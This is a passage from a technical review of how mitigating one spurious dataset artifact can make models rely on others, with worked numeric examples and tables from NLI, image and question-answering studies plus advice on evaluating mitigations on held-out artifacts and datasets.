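Most datasets contain several artifacts, so a model that stops using one can rely on another. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that removing known artifacts can lead models to exploit unknown ones, which tests for the known artifacts would not reveal. Controlled experiments confirm that this happens, though some published measurements probably exaggerate it. A few mitigations have reduced reliance on several artifacts at once.

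### Three ways to strengthen a second artifact

Suppose 100 NLI training pairs have a negative word in the hypothesis (the numbers here are made up). These pairs have two artifacts, word overlap and negation. Overlap predicts entailment when it is full and non-entailment otherwise, while negation always predicts non-entailment. The table groups the pairs by which artifact predicts the correct label. The last two columns show each group's total weight after reweighting against overlap, when the bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 to the label that overlap predicts.

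| Pair | Entailed? | Overlap | Negation | Pairs | Weight at 0.8 | Weight at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge left. / Nobody saw the actor. | No | Right | Right | 60 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| The judge did not sleep and the actor ran. / The judge did not sleep. | Yes | Right | Wrong | 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| If the judge did not sleep, the actor ran. / The judge did not sleep. | No | Wrong | Right | 19 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
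| The room was empty. / Nobody was there. | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Before reweighting, overlap gives the correct label for 80 pairs and negation for 79, so a model could use either. At a confidence of 0.8, the pairs that overlap labels correctly carry exactly half of the total weight, so overlap no longer helps. Negation is then the easiest remaining pattern, and a model that can't easily learn the task itself will use it instead.

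Reweighting also weakens the evidence against the negation rule. The overlap rule correctly labels 20 of the 21 pairs that contradict the negation rule, so those pairs lose most of their weight. As a result, the share of the total weight on pairs that the negation rule labels correctly rises from 79% to 85%. MNLI has a similar problem. Half of its full-overlap counterexamples have a negation only in the premise, so giving them more influence also teaches the model a rule about negation.

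The third mechanism is reversal, which happens when the bias-only model is overconfident. If overlap is right with probability $c$ and the bias-only model always has confidence $b$, the odds that overlap is right in the reweighted data are

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}$$

These odds are even when $b = c$. When $c = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, they are 0.44, so overlap is right for only 31% of the weight, and a model can lower its loss by predicting the opposite of what overlap suggests. Most of the weight is now on pairs in the third row, where negation suggests that opposite label, and negation is right for 89% of the total weight. The product of experts has the same problem. A main model that could see only overlap would have the lowest loss when its odds for the label that overlap suggests equalled this expression.

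In place of a known artifact, Utama and colleagues use a shallow model that they choose to be far more confident than accurate. Without annealing, reweighting with such a model discourages the main model from using whatever patterns the shallow model has learned.

Confidence regularisation can't cause this reversal, because it flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order. It also keeps every example in training. It should therefore strengthen other artifacts less than the other two methods do.

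### A planted artifact that the mitigation ignores

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this by planting two independent artifacts in each of six tasks and training BERT with a mitigation against only one of them. Three of the tasks use pairs of number sequences and three pairs of sentences. The targeted artifact is a token that appears with one label, such as the number 1 in either sequence. The other, hidden artifact is a match between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both.

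They measured how often the model predicted the label that an artifact suggests. The test data were balanced, so a value of 0.5 means the artifact has no influence. The table gives the values for the hidden artifact, along with BERT's accuracy without mitigation on a test set that contains neither artifact.

| Task | Accuracy without artifacts | No mitigation | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
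|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Compare two sums | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Check divisibility by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Resolve a pronoun by common sense | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

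All three methods reduced the targeted artifact's average value across the tasks, from 0.94 to 0.49 with reweighting, 0.50 with the product of experts and 0.55 with confidence regularisation. Reliance on the hidden artifact rose in every task with the first two methods, but in only three of the six with confidence regularisation. This agrees with the expectation above, although confidence regularisation also reduced the targeted artifact less, leaving its value at 0.68 on the pronoun task.

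On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, BERT came to rely almost entirely on the hidden artifact. It cannot do either task, so once the targeted artifact was useless, the hidden one was the only pattern left that it could use to predict the label. The change was small on the easy comparison of first numbers. But reliance on a hidden artifact can grow even when BERT is able to do the task. It solves the "and" and "or" task perfectly when no artifact is present, yet reweighting raised the hidden artifact's value from 0.64 to 0.90. Accuracy on the test set without artifacts stayed at 99.7%, so that result would not have revealed the problem.

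### Two artifacts in one photograph

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The task in their dataset, UrbanCars, is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. They pasted each car onto an urban or country background and added either an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, or a country object, such as a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each independently match the car's class 95% of the time, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither matches in 0.25%.

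They measured three gaps, each the difference between accuracy on one kind of image and in-distribution accuracy. The three kinds are images where only the background is uncommon for the car's class, images where only the object is, and images where both are. The table shows two methods that use group labels, Group DRO and subsampling. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest.

| Method | Artifact labels used in training | In-distribution | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both |
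|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

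Using labels for one artifact narrowed the accuracy gap for that artifact but widened the gap for the other. Li and colleagues found the same with two more methods, and across all four the untargeted gap grew by a factor of 1.21 to 3.90. The smallest of these increases could be noise. The supplement to their study, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), reports 500 test images, so only about 125 have just one uncommon feature of a given kind. An accuracy near 85% on those images has a standard error of about three points. The increases for Group DRO and subsampling are far larger than that.

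Subsampling can discard most of the training data. Each class has 4,000 training images, of which about 200 have an uncommon background, so balancing the backgrounds keeps about 800 of the 8,000 images. On average, only 40 of those have an uncommon object, down from 400 in the full training set. When subsampling uses labels for both artifacts, the smallest groups have about ten images each, so only about 80 images remain, which explains the low in-distribution accuracy.

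Methods that guess the groups have a related problem, because the guess depends on which artifact the model has learned so far. After one epoch of ordinary training, the model's answers matched the background label for 82.6% of validation images and the object label for 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The stopping epoch determined which artifact JTT countered. When JTT reweighted the errors of the first epoch's model, the background gap was −8.1 and the object gap was −13.3. With the second epoch's model, the gaps were −23.3 and −5.3.

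Li and colleagues also found an artifact in ImageNet itself. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton images in the validation set do, so ordinary validation could not reveal it. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

The ImageNet evidence for displacement is weaker than the UrbanCars evidence. For example, changing the texture of training images reduced reliance on texture, but the accuracy gain on cartons from adding a watermark rose from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images.

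### When a wider gap does not mean more reliance

Li and colleagues read a wider gap as greater reliance on the untargeted artifact, but it could widen without any such change. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a linear model in which the task and each artifact contribute independently to a score. A positive score gives the right answer, and a pattern that is right with probability $\rho$ contributes

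$$s = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

with a minus sign on images where it misleads. An artifact that is right 95% of the time therefore contributes 2.94. Suppose that the car itself gives the right answer 90% of the time, which contributes 2.20. The table shows the score on images where the car is informative, before and after a mitigation removes the background's contribution.

| What misleads | Before | After |
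|---|---|---|
| Object only | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |
| Background only | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14 |
| Both | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.69 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |

The size of the object's contribution stays at 2.94. But when only the object is misleading, the model now misclassifies the image because the background no longer outweighs the object. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. In this model, countering another artifact can lower accuracy on some groups but never on the worst group.

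The UrbanCars results partly fit this explanation. In all eight runs with labels for one artifact, the gap with both features uncommon shrank. Group accuracies allow a more direct check. With ordinary training, on images with an uncommon background, changing the object from common to uncommon lowers accuracy by about 54 points (the gap goes from −15.3 to −69.2). After subsampling by background, the same change lowers it by 37 points. In seven of the eight runs, the untargeted artifact made less difference than with ordinary training on images where the targeted one misleads. It made more difference where the targeted artifact helps, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network came to rely on it more. Ravichander and colleagues' results are uncertain in the same way, because a strong targeted artifact could have masked the other's influence. A better measurement would be to swap the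 object in each image and record the change in the log-odds of the answer.

When only one artifact is mitigated, the model makes new errors on images it used to get right. Alavi confirmed this with bird photographs that had two artifacts, the background and a watermark. Removing the link between background and label lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The same change raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and countering both artifacts in training raised it to 98.2%.

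The theory assumes that the artifacts are independent given the label and that the mitigation edits every training example. In simulations where the mitigation edited only half of them, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. *Peel, Don't Whack* is a recent single-author preprint that discloses the use of AI tools to develop the theory and draft the proofs. The small example above is easy to check by hand, but the general results need independent checking.

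### Measuring several artifacts in question answering

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, measured how countering one artifact affects others on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They considered seven artifacts:

- the distance between the answer and the nearest question word
- the number of words that the question and passage share
- the answer's position in the passage
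- the similarity between the question's and the answer's keywords
- the length of the answer
- the number of names in the passage of the type that the question asks for
- the answer's position relative to the question's subject

For each artifact, they split the validation questions at a threshold, such as answers of up to four words and longer ones, and compared the share of exactly correct answers on the two sides. To allow for chance, they drew 800 questions from each side 100 times. Their measure, called prediction bias, is

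$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{better}} - U_{\text{worse}})$$

where $L$ is the 2.5th percentile of the scores on the side where the model does better and $U$ is the 97.5th percentile on the other side. If a model scored 85% and 75%, for instance, $L$ would be about 82.5 and $U$ about 78, giving a prediction bias of 4.5 points instead of ten.

Mikula and colleagues discuss two weaknesses of the measure. It can fall because the model has become worse on the easier side, so they also report accuracy on the harder side. The questions on one side may also be harder for everyone. They estimated this natural difference from disagreements between human annotators and found it considerable only for answer length.

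They trained BERT against six of the artifacts, one at a time, with three mitigations. These were confidence regularisation, the learned mixin with penalty, and resampling, which repeats questions from the smaller side until the two sides are equal in size. Only resampling reduced reliance on the targeted artifact every time, though the learned mixin reduced it most on average.

Mikula and colleagues report that, in the cases where each method worked best on its target, prediction bias for the other artifacts rose by an average of 0.31 with confidence regularisation, 0.38 with resampling and 0.6 with the learned mixin. The units are unclear, because the text elsewhere gives changes in prediction bias in points, but the caption of the figure with these results calls them relative changes. If 0.31 is in points, it is far too small to matter, especially as each result comes from a single training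 run. If it is a relative change, prediction bias for the other artifacts rose by 31 to 60%, which would be serious. The numbers can't be safely quoted as percentages or points until somebody recomputes them from the published code.

The ranking, with confidence regularisation lowest, fits the other evidence, but the settings may have influenced it. Mikula and colleagues tuned the learned mixin and confidence regularisation on the word-distance artifact and kept those settings for the other five artifacts. Their bias-only models also gave probabilities close to 1 on many examples, which pushed the main model away from right answers. They had to scale these probabilities down, as expected from the reversed-odds calculation above.

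A higher score on other datasets does not show which artifacts a model uses. Confidence regularisation against word distance raised the average F1 on three other question-answering datasets by 2.8 points, but prediction bias for word distance also rose by 1.1 points. This may be partly because those datasets share SQuAD's artifacts.

Mikula and colleagues cite a 2020 framework by Wu, Moosavi and co-authors that models several artifacts at once in question answering, but they did not include it in their comparison.

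### Social stereotypes in language models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran a similar test on ten language models with one to seven billion parameters. Their study is about social stereotypes, not dataset artifacts, so it applies here only by analogy. They targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession one at a time, and tested all four each time. Two of their four methods remove a direction associated with the stereotype from the model's internal activations. Of the other two, one edits the model's weights and the other adds an instruction to the prompt.

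The test, StereoSet, gives a sentence with three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The combined score is

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

where LMS is the percentage of items on which the model prefers at least one of the related continuations to the unrelated one, and SS is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. Of 160 experiments, 20.6% significantly improved the score for the targeted category. Of the evaluations on other categories, 31.5% showed a significant decline.

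These figures show that the interventions often do harm, but they don't show that one stereotype replaced another. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has a combined score of 72. If its LMS fell to 80 and its SS stayed the same, the combined score would fall to 64 even though the model was no more stereotyped. The interventions seem likely to have caused general damage in many of the runs, since the average score for profession fell by 3.16 points when profession was the target. Religion also has only 78 items, so an SS near 50 has a standard error of almost six points.

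The analogy is also limited because these methods alter a finished model, so there are no training examples to reweight and the three mechanisms above do not apply. Chand and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of the categories overlap, and its representations of artifacts could overlap too.

### When a mitigation helps with more than its target

Countering one artifact sometimes has little effect on another. For example, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' mitigations for hypothesis artifacts hardly changed HANS scores. Other mitigations have helped with several artifacts. Utama and colleagues' shallow model raised HANS scores without any information about overlap. On UrbanCars, Group DRO and subsampling narrowed all three gaps when they used labels for both artifacts. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image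 and combines the layers' outputs. It reduced the gaps to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9 and kept in-distribution accuracy at 96.7%.

In question answering, the broadest improvement came from changing the training data. For AdversarialQA, people wrote questions to fool an existing model. A model trained on AdversarialQA relied less than a SQuAD-trained model on every artifact whose prediction bias exceeded the human level.

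In most of these cases, training gives more influence to examples that contradict several artifacts at once. In the table of 100 NLI pairs, only one pair contradicted both overlap and negation. If the numbers in the second and fourth rows were exchanged, 20 pairs would contradict both. Reweighting against overlap, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, would then reduce the share of the weight on pairs where negation gives the right label from 79% to 63%. The same method can therefore strengthen or weaken a second artifact, depending on how many of its counterexamples also contradict the first. A researcher can count these shared counterexamples for any pair of known artifacts before choosing a mitigation.

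Alavi tried to cover many artifacts by rewriting MNLI sentences in twelve ways. A model trained on all twelve kinds of rewrite scored 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62.8% for the best automatically selected subset and 59.0% without rewrites. HANS scores vary so much between seeds that the 1.9-point lead over the subset doesn't mean much, but the result gives no reason to use fewer kinds of rewrite.

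A mitigation that covers several artifacts still helps only with those it covers. In an image experiment with eight planted artifacts, Alavi countered four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a mitigation for several artifacts at once, leaves how they interact as an open question. Examples that contradict every artifact also quickly become scarce as the number of artifacts grows. If UrbanCars had a third artifact of the same strength, a class of 4,000 training images would contain, on average, only 0.5 images in which all three were misleading.

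## How can a mitigation be tested on held-out artifacts and several distributions?

To test whether a mitigation helps beyond its target, a researcher needs test data with artifacts that were not used to design or tune it. The researcher can set aside a known artifact until the final test, plant an artificial one in the data, or use a different dataset for the same task, which will probably have different artifacts. A study can combine these and report a separate score for each type and strength of distribution shift.

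*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends that future benchmarks include several training and test splits, ranging from in-distribution to extreme shifts, with different artifacts. VQA-CP varies only one correlation, between a question's opening and its answer. A method should improve results across a range of these settings before researchers call it valuable, and a radar plot may show this better than a single average. Teney and colleagues also recommend pairs of examples in which a small edit changes the right answer, to check that the model's answer changes too. On any benchmark, researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, show that a regulariser's effect grows with its weight, and average results over several seeds when gains are small.

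### Withholding or planting an artifact

A researcher with a list of known artifacts can target each in turn and hold out the rest for testing. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this with two artifacts and found that targeting one gave almost no benefit on the other.

A planted artifact can test a mitigation on a bias its designer never considered. Utama and colleagues added a number to 30% of MNLI hypotheses and made four versions of the training data, in which the number agreed with the label in 60, 70, 80 or 90% of those cases. A model trained on this data with a mitigation for word overlap could be tested on the same sentences with the right number and with a wrong one. The gap in accuracy would show how the mitigation affects the model's use of the number.

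The researcher knows exactly how strong a planted artifact is and which label is correct. But a number at the start of a sentence is much easier to learn than most natural artifacts, so a mitigation might work on it and still fail on those. The researcher must also choose how often the planted artifact and the targeted one mislead in the same pairs, because this overlap affects whether reweighting against one strengthens or weakens the other. Testing both a version with many shared counterexamples and one with few is fairer than testing either alone.

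Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that the usual benchmarks have unrealistically strong and common artifacts. They define the magnitude of an artifact value $a$ as

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(y)\,\Vert\,P(y \mid a)\bigr)$$

which measures how far the labels of examples with that value differ from the labels overall. Prevalence is the share of examples whose artifact value has a magnitude above some threshold. In the standard benchmarks the prevalence is 1, because every image has, say, a land or a water background and both predict the label. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for gender as a predictor of skateboards in COCO, a large photograph collection, and 0.15 for race as a predictor of risk level in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. They report that mitigations which work without artifact labels fail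 when prevalence is low.

Each of these figures covers a single artifact, so they don't show that most examples in COCO are free of artifacts. They are a good reason to vary prevalence as well as strength, which is easy with a planted artifact. The number that Utama and colleagues planted has a prevalence of 0.3, and its magnitude runs from about 0.14 at 60% agreement to 0.93 at 90%. Kuang and colleagues also suggest including training data with no artifact, because someone applying a mitigation often doesn't know whether there is one.

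### Seven artifacts in one dataset

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, planted seven artifacts at once in a dataset called Biased MNIST. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell, and the task is to name the digit. The artifacts are the background colour, the digit's colour, the digit's position, the shapes in the other cells, the colour of those shapes, the texture and the texture's colour. Each artifact has ten possible values, one paired with each digit. It takes the value paired with the correct digit in 70% of training images, but only at the chance rate of 10% in the test set.

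No single artifact is very reliable, but the seven together are. If they vary independently, at least four of them indicate the right digit in 87% of the training images, so a model could do well in training without recognising digits.

Shrestha and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven mitigations on Biased MNIST, on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the artifact is gender, and on GQA-OOD. On each dataset, all methods used the same network and the same kind of search for settings. Five mitigations need artifact labels. Group upweighting divides each example's loss by the size of its group, and LNL trains the main network so that a second network cannot recover the artifact from the main network's representation. The other three are Group DRO, IRM and a version of RUBi that gets the labels directly. LFF and spectral decoupling need no labels. LFF trains a deliberately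 biased model and gives more weight to examples on which that model has a high loss, and spectral decoupling penalises the size of the network's outputs. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups, or over common and rare answers for GQA-OOD.

| Method | Artifact labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
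| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LFF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

Group DRO gains 8.2 points on CelebA and loses 14.8 on Biased MNIST. The Biased MNIST scores are averaged over three seeds and, for the methods with labels, also over seven experiments that each label a different artifact. The CelebA and GQA-OOD models ran only once because of the compute required, so the smaller differences there are hard to interpret, such as spectral decoupling's 2.1-point lead over ordinary training on GQA-OOD.

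Shrestha and colleagues checked what happened to the unlabelled artifacts by comparing accuracy on images where an artifact matched the digit with accuracy on the other images. The gap was generally larger when the method had no labels for that artifact. Group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi had small gaps for the labelled artifact but large gaps for the others.

The exception was the digit's position, where the gaps were only 2.2 to 8.7 points whether or not the method had labels. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their network could not use position. When they added layers that supply coordinates, the gaps grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. A mitigation can therefore pass a held-out test simply because the architecture cannot use the artifact. The test is evidence for the mitigation only if the same architecture fails it after ordinary training.

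Hidden artifacts don't fully explain the low scores on Biased MNIST, because the methods that use labels still scored below ordinary training when they had labels for all seven artifacts. Those seven artifacts have ten million possible combinations of values, and most combinations have few training examples or none. A similar problem occurs on GQA-OOD, where Group DRO scored 46.9% when the labels divided the questions into two groups but 10.8% when there were 115 groups.

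Another experiment varied the validation data. Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method, with different learning rates and weight decays, and selected among them by

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on it. An $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the training proportions, 0 counts all groups equally, and −1 favours rare groups. Take two groups with 90% and 10% of the data. A model that scores 95% and 60% on them beats one that scores 88% and 80% when $\alpha=1$ (91.5 against 87.2), but loses when $\alpha=0$ (77.5 against 84.0).

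They tried seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, varied most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, the same three methods with labels that had gained there. LNL and IRM varied least but did no better than ordinary training. The scores in the table come from models selected with $\alpha=0$, so the CelebA gains may depend on having validation data with group labels.

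Shrestha and colleagues recommend testing on artifacts both with and without labels, controlling the number and strength of the artifacts, and trying tuning data that differ from the test distribution. Their conclusion that the field should focus on methods that need no artifact labels goes beyond their evidence. Only LFF clearly beats ordinary training on Biased MNIST, and it scores below ordinary training on CelebA.

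### Other datasets for the same task

Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularisation. One version targeted word overlap, and the others used their shallow model in place of a known artifact. They tested the models on four other NLI datasets without changing any settings. SICK has sentences about everyday scenes, SciTail comes from science questions, RTE comes from a series of public challenges, and the GLUE diagnostic set covers various linguistic phenomena.

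Utama and colleagues' main text doesn't give the sizes of these test sets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, list sizes for all four, although their RTE has two labels and Utama and colleagues used a version with three. If a share $b$ of $n$ pairs is right only for the first model and a share $c$ only for the second, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

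$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The last column is based on two assumptions: exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the pairs, and each test used the full dataset.

| Dataset | BERT | Targets overlap | Shallow model | Shallow model with annealing | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 | 9,927 | 0.3 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | about 5,750 | 0.4 |
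| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 1,104 | 1.0 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 | 27,026 | 0.2 |

The 0.6-point drop on the diagnostic set amounts to about seven pairs. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 22,000 pairs, before allowing for seed variance. The drop on RTE is also within the noise, as are the shallow model's gains on RTE and the diagnostic set. Sampling error alone can't explain most of the differences on SICK and SciTail.

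Utama and colleagues conclude that the shallow model gives better overall robustness, because it gained on all four datasets, by an average of 1.1 points. The overlap version gained an average of 0.4. But most of this lead comes from SICK. On the other three datasets, the shallow model gained an average of 0.4 points and the overlap version 0.1.

The overlap version may also have gained simply because it predicts entailment less often. Only 29% of the SICK pairs and 37% of the SciTail pairs are entailments, against 42% of the diagnostic set and half of the two-label RTE, so such a model would gain most on SICK and SciTail. Accuracy on each label would show whether this happened.

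Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for cross-dataset testing. They trained on SNLI, split each of 14 other datasets into validation and test parts, and averaged the test accuracies. They applied five mitigations for hypothesis artifacts to a small recurrent network.

| Training | SNLI | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial | 78.4 | 50.5 |
| Instance weighting | 75.4 | 49.9 |
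| Product of experts | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Learned mixin | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 55.0 | 51.0 |

All five raise the average, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that mitigations help models generalise. The product of experts gains 3.3 points, though it still does slightly worse than a random forest with 19 hand-made features, at 53.2%. The 0.5-point gain from instance weighting is not convincing, because the average has a standard error of about 0.4 points and nearly half of its variance comes from one dataset with 153 test pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report no spread across seeds for these results. They chose the settings on the validation parts of the same 14 datasets, so their benchmark tests a known collection of shifts, not held-out artifacts.

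Differences in labelling make the average harder to interpret. Six of the datasets have only entailment and non-entailment, so Zhang and colleagues add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction. SciTail has no contradictions, so they drop that label and rescale the other probabilities. The boundary between neutral and contradiction can also differ between datasets with the same three labels, as the HANS pairs about the judge and the actor showed. A model could therefore lose accuracy on a new dataset because it correctly follows MNLI's labelling rules.

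A baseline that always answers neutral, or non-entailment where there are two labels, averages 47.1%. It beats fine-tuned BERT on five of the 14 datasets, though by less than a point on three of them. A model could therefore raise its score on several datasets at once by answering entailment less often.

A new dataset can also share the old one's artifacts. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scores 43.7% on one of the MNLI test sets, where the constant answer scores 31.8%. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both datasets and probably had similar writing habits. On SICK the same classifier scores 34.3%, far below the constant answer's 56.8%. Running the bias-only model on a new dataset is an easy way to check for a shared artifact before using the dataset as a held-out test.

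### Many challenge sets for one task

*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) comes closest to targeting each artifact in turn. It trains BERT on MNLI with mitigations for word overlap, hypothesis artifacts and sentence length, then tests every model on the same challenge sets. The table shows four of these sets. "Hypothesis patterns" has about 370 MNLI pairs in which surface patterns suggest the wrong label, and "word meaning" tests relations such as synonyms and antonyms. The average was calculated for this report and covers all seven challenge sets in the study's comparison of these models.

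| Target and method | HANS | SNLI-hard | Hypothesis patterns | Word meaning | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 75.1 |
| Overlap, reweighting | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 87.0 | 75.2 |
| Overlap, product of experts | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| Hypothesis, reweighting | 65.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 86.0 | 75.7 |
| Hypothesis, product of experts | 63.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 75.1 |
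| Length, reweighting | 56.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 85.7 | 74.2 |
| Length, product of experts | 59.5 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 85.5 | 74.8 |
| All three, weights multiplied | 54.6 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 86.8 | 73.6 |
| All three, ensemble of reweighted models | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 77.0 |

The product of experts against overlap gains 7.2 points on HANS and loses on five of the other six sets. Its average rises by 0.3, which does not show either the gain or the losses. Reweighting against length does best on hypothesis patterns but worst on HANS among the mitigations that target a single artifact. Some of these differences are small. The 3.8-point loss on hypothesis patterns, for example, amounts to about 14 pairs, though both mitigations for overlap show a similar loss.

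Multiplying the three sets of weights gives the worst HANS score, while an ensemble of the three reweighted models has the best average. A fair baseline for that ensemble would be three ordinary BERT models combined in the same way, because ensembling often improves scores without any mitigation.

The study also measures how scores on the challenge sets correlate across ten NLI models, from older recurrent networks to RoBERTa-large. These correlations mostly show that stronger models do better on everything. The correlation between HANS and hypothesis patterns, calculated from the study's tables, is 0.90 across the ten models but −0.81 across ordinary BERT and the six BERT models with a mitigation for one artifact. The second figure is rough, since it comes from seven models and one small test set, but it is more relevant to choosing a held-out artifact. A held-out test adds little if its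 scores rise and fall with scores on the target artifact whenever the mitigation changes.

Which artifacts count as held out also depends on the method. In another experiment, the study doubles the training data by swapping premises and hypotheses. Accuracy rises from 82.6% to 86.8% on a challenge set built by swapping sentences, but that set closely matches the new training data. The average gain of 3.0 points on stress tests, which add distracting text or spelling errors, is better evidence of a wider effect.

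### When benchmarks rank methods differently

In *UNMASK*, the product of experts improves BERT on HANS far more than DFR does, but DFR does better on CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the artifact is the mention of a demographic group. Worst-group accuracy is 59.0% with ordinary training, 66.0% with the product of experts and 71.8% with DFR. The product of experts hardly changes accuracy on SNLI (80.2% against 80.1%).

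Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found larger reversals in published results for 22 methods. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues argue against averaging such results, because the benchmarks may measure different things. They propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

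- Ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark agrees most with benchmarks where the artifact causes a similar amount of difficulty.

They measure that difficulty by training one model in the ordinary way and another with rare groups upweighted, then comparing the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

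$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y\mid X, M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

A high $K$ means that the artifact was probably a major cause of the ordinary model's errors. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Methods may rank differently on NICO++ because artifacts are not its main difficulty. MNLI fails the third condition, and ImageNetBG, a test of changed image backgrounds, fails all three.

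Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to trust the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of their own data. Computing $K$ for those data requires group labels, so the advice doesn't help with an unknown artifact. A similar $K$ also doesn't guarantee that the same method will be best. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, and $K$ was 1.32 for both. In their own evaluation, plain reweighting was best on Citybirds and LISA was best on Waterbirds, where DFR had led the published results. First place in a ranking of 22 methods is probably too unstable to mean much. Including Citybirds may also make Waterbirds look more valid, since it adds a nearly identical benchmark to compare Waterbirds with.

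### Keeping an artifact held out

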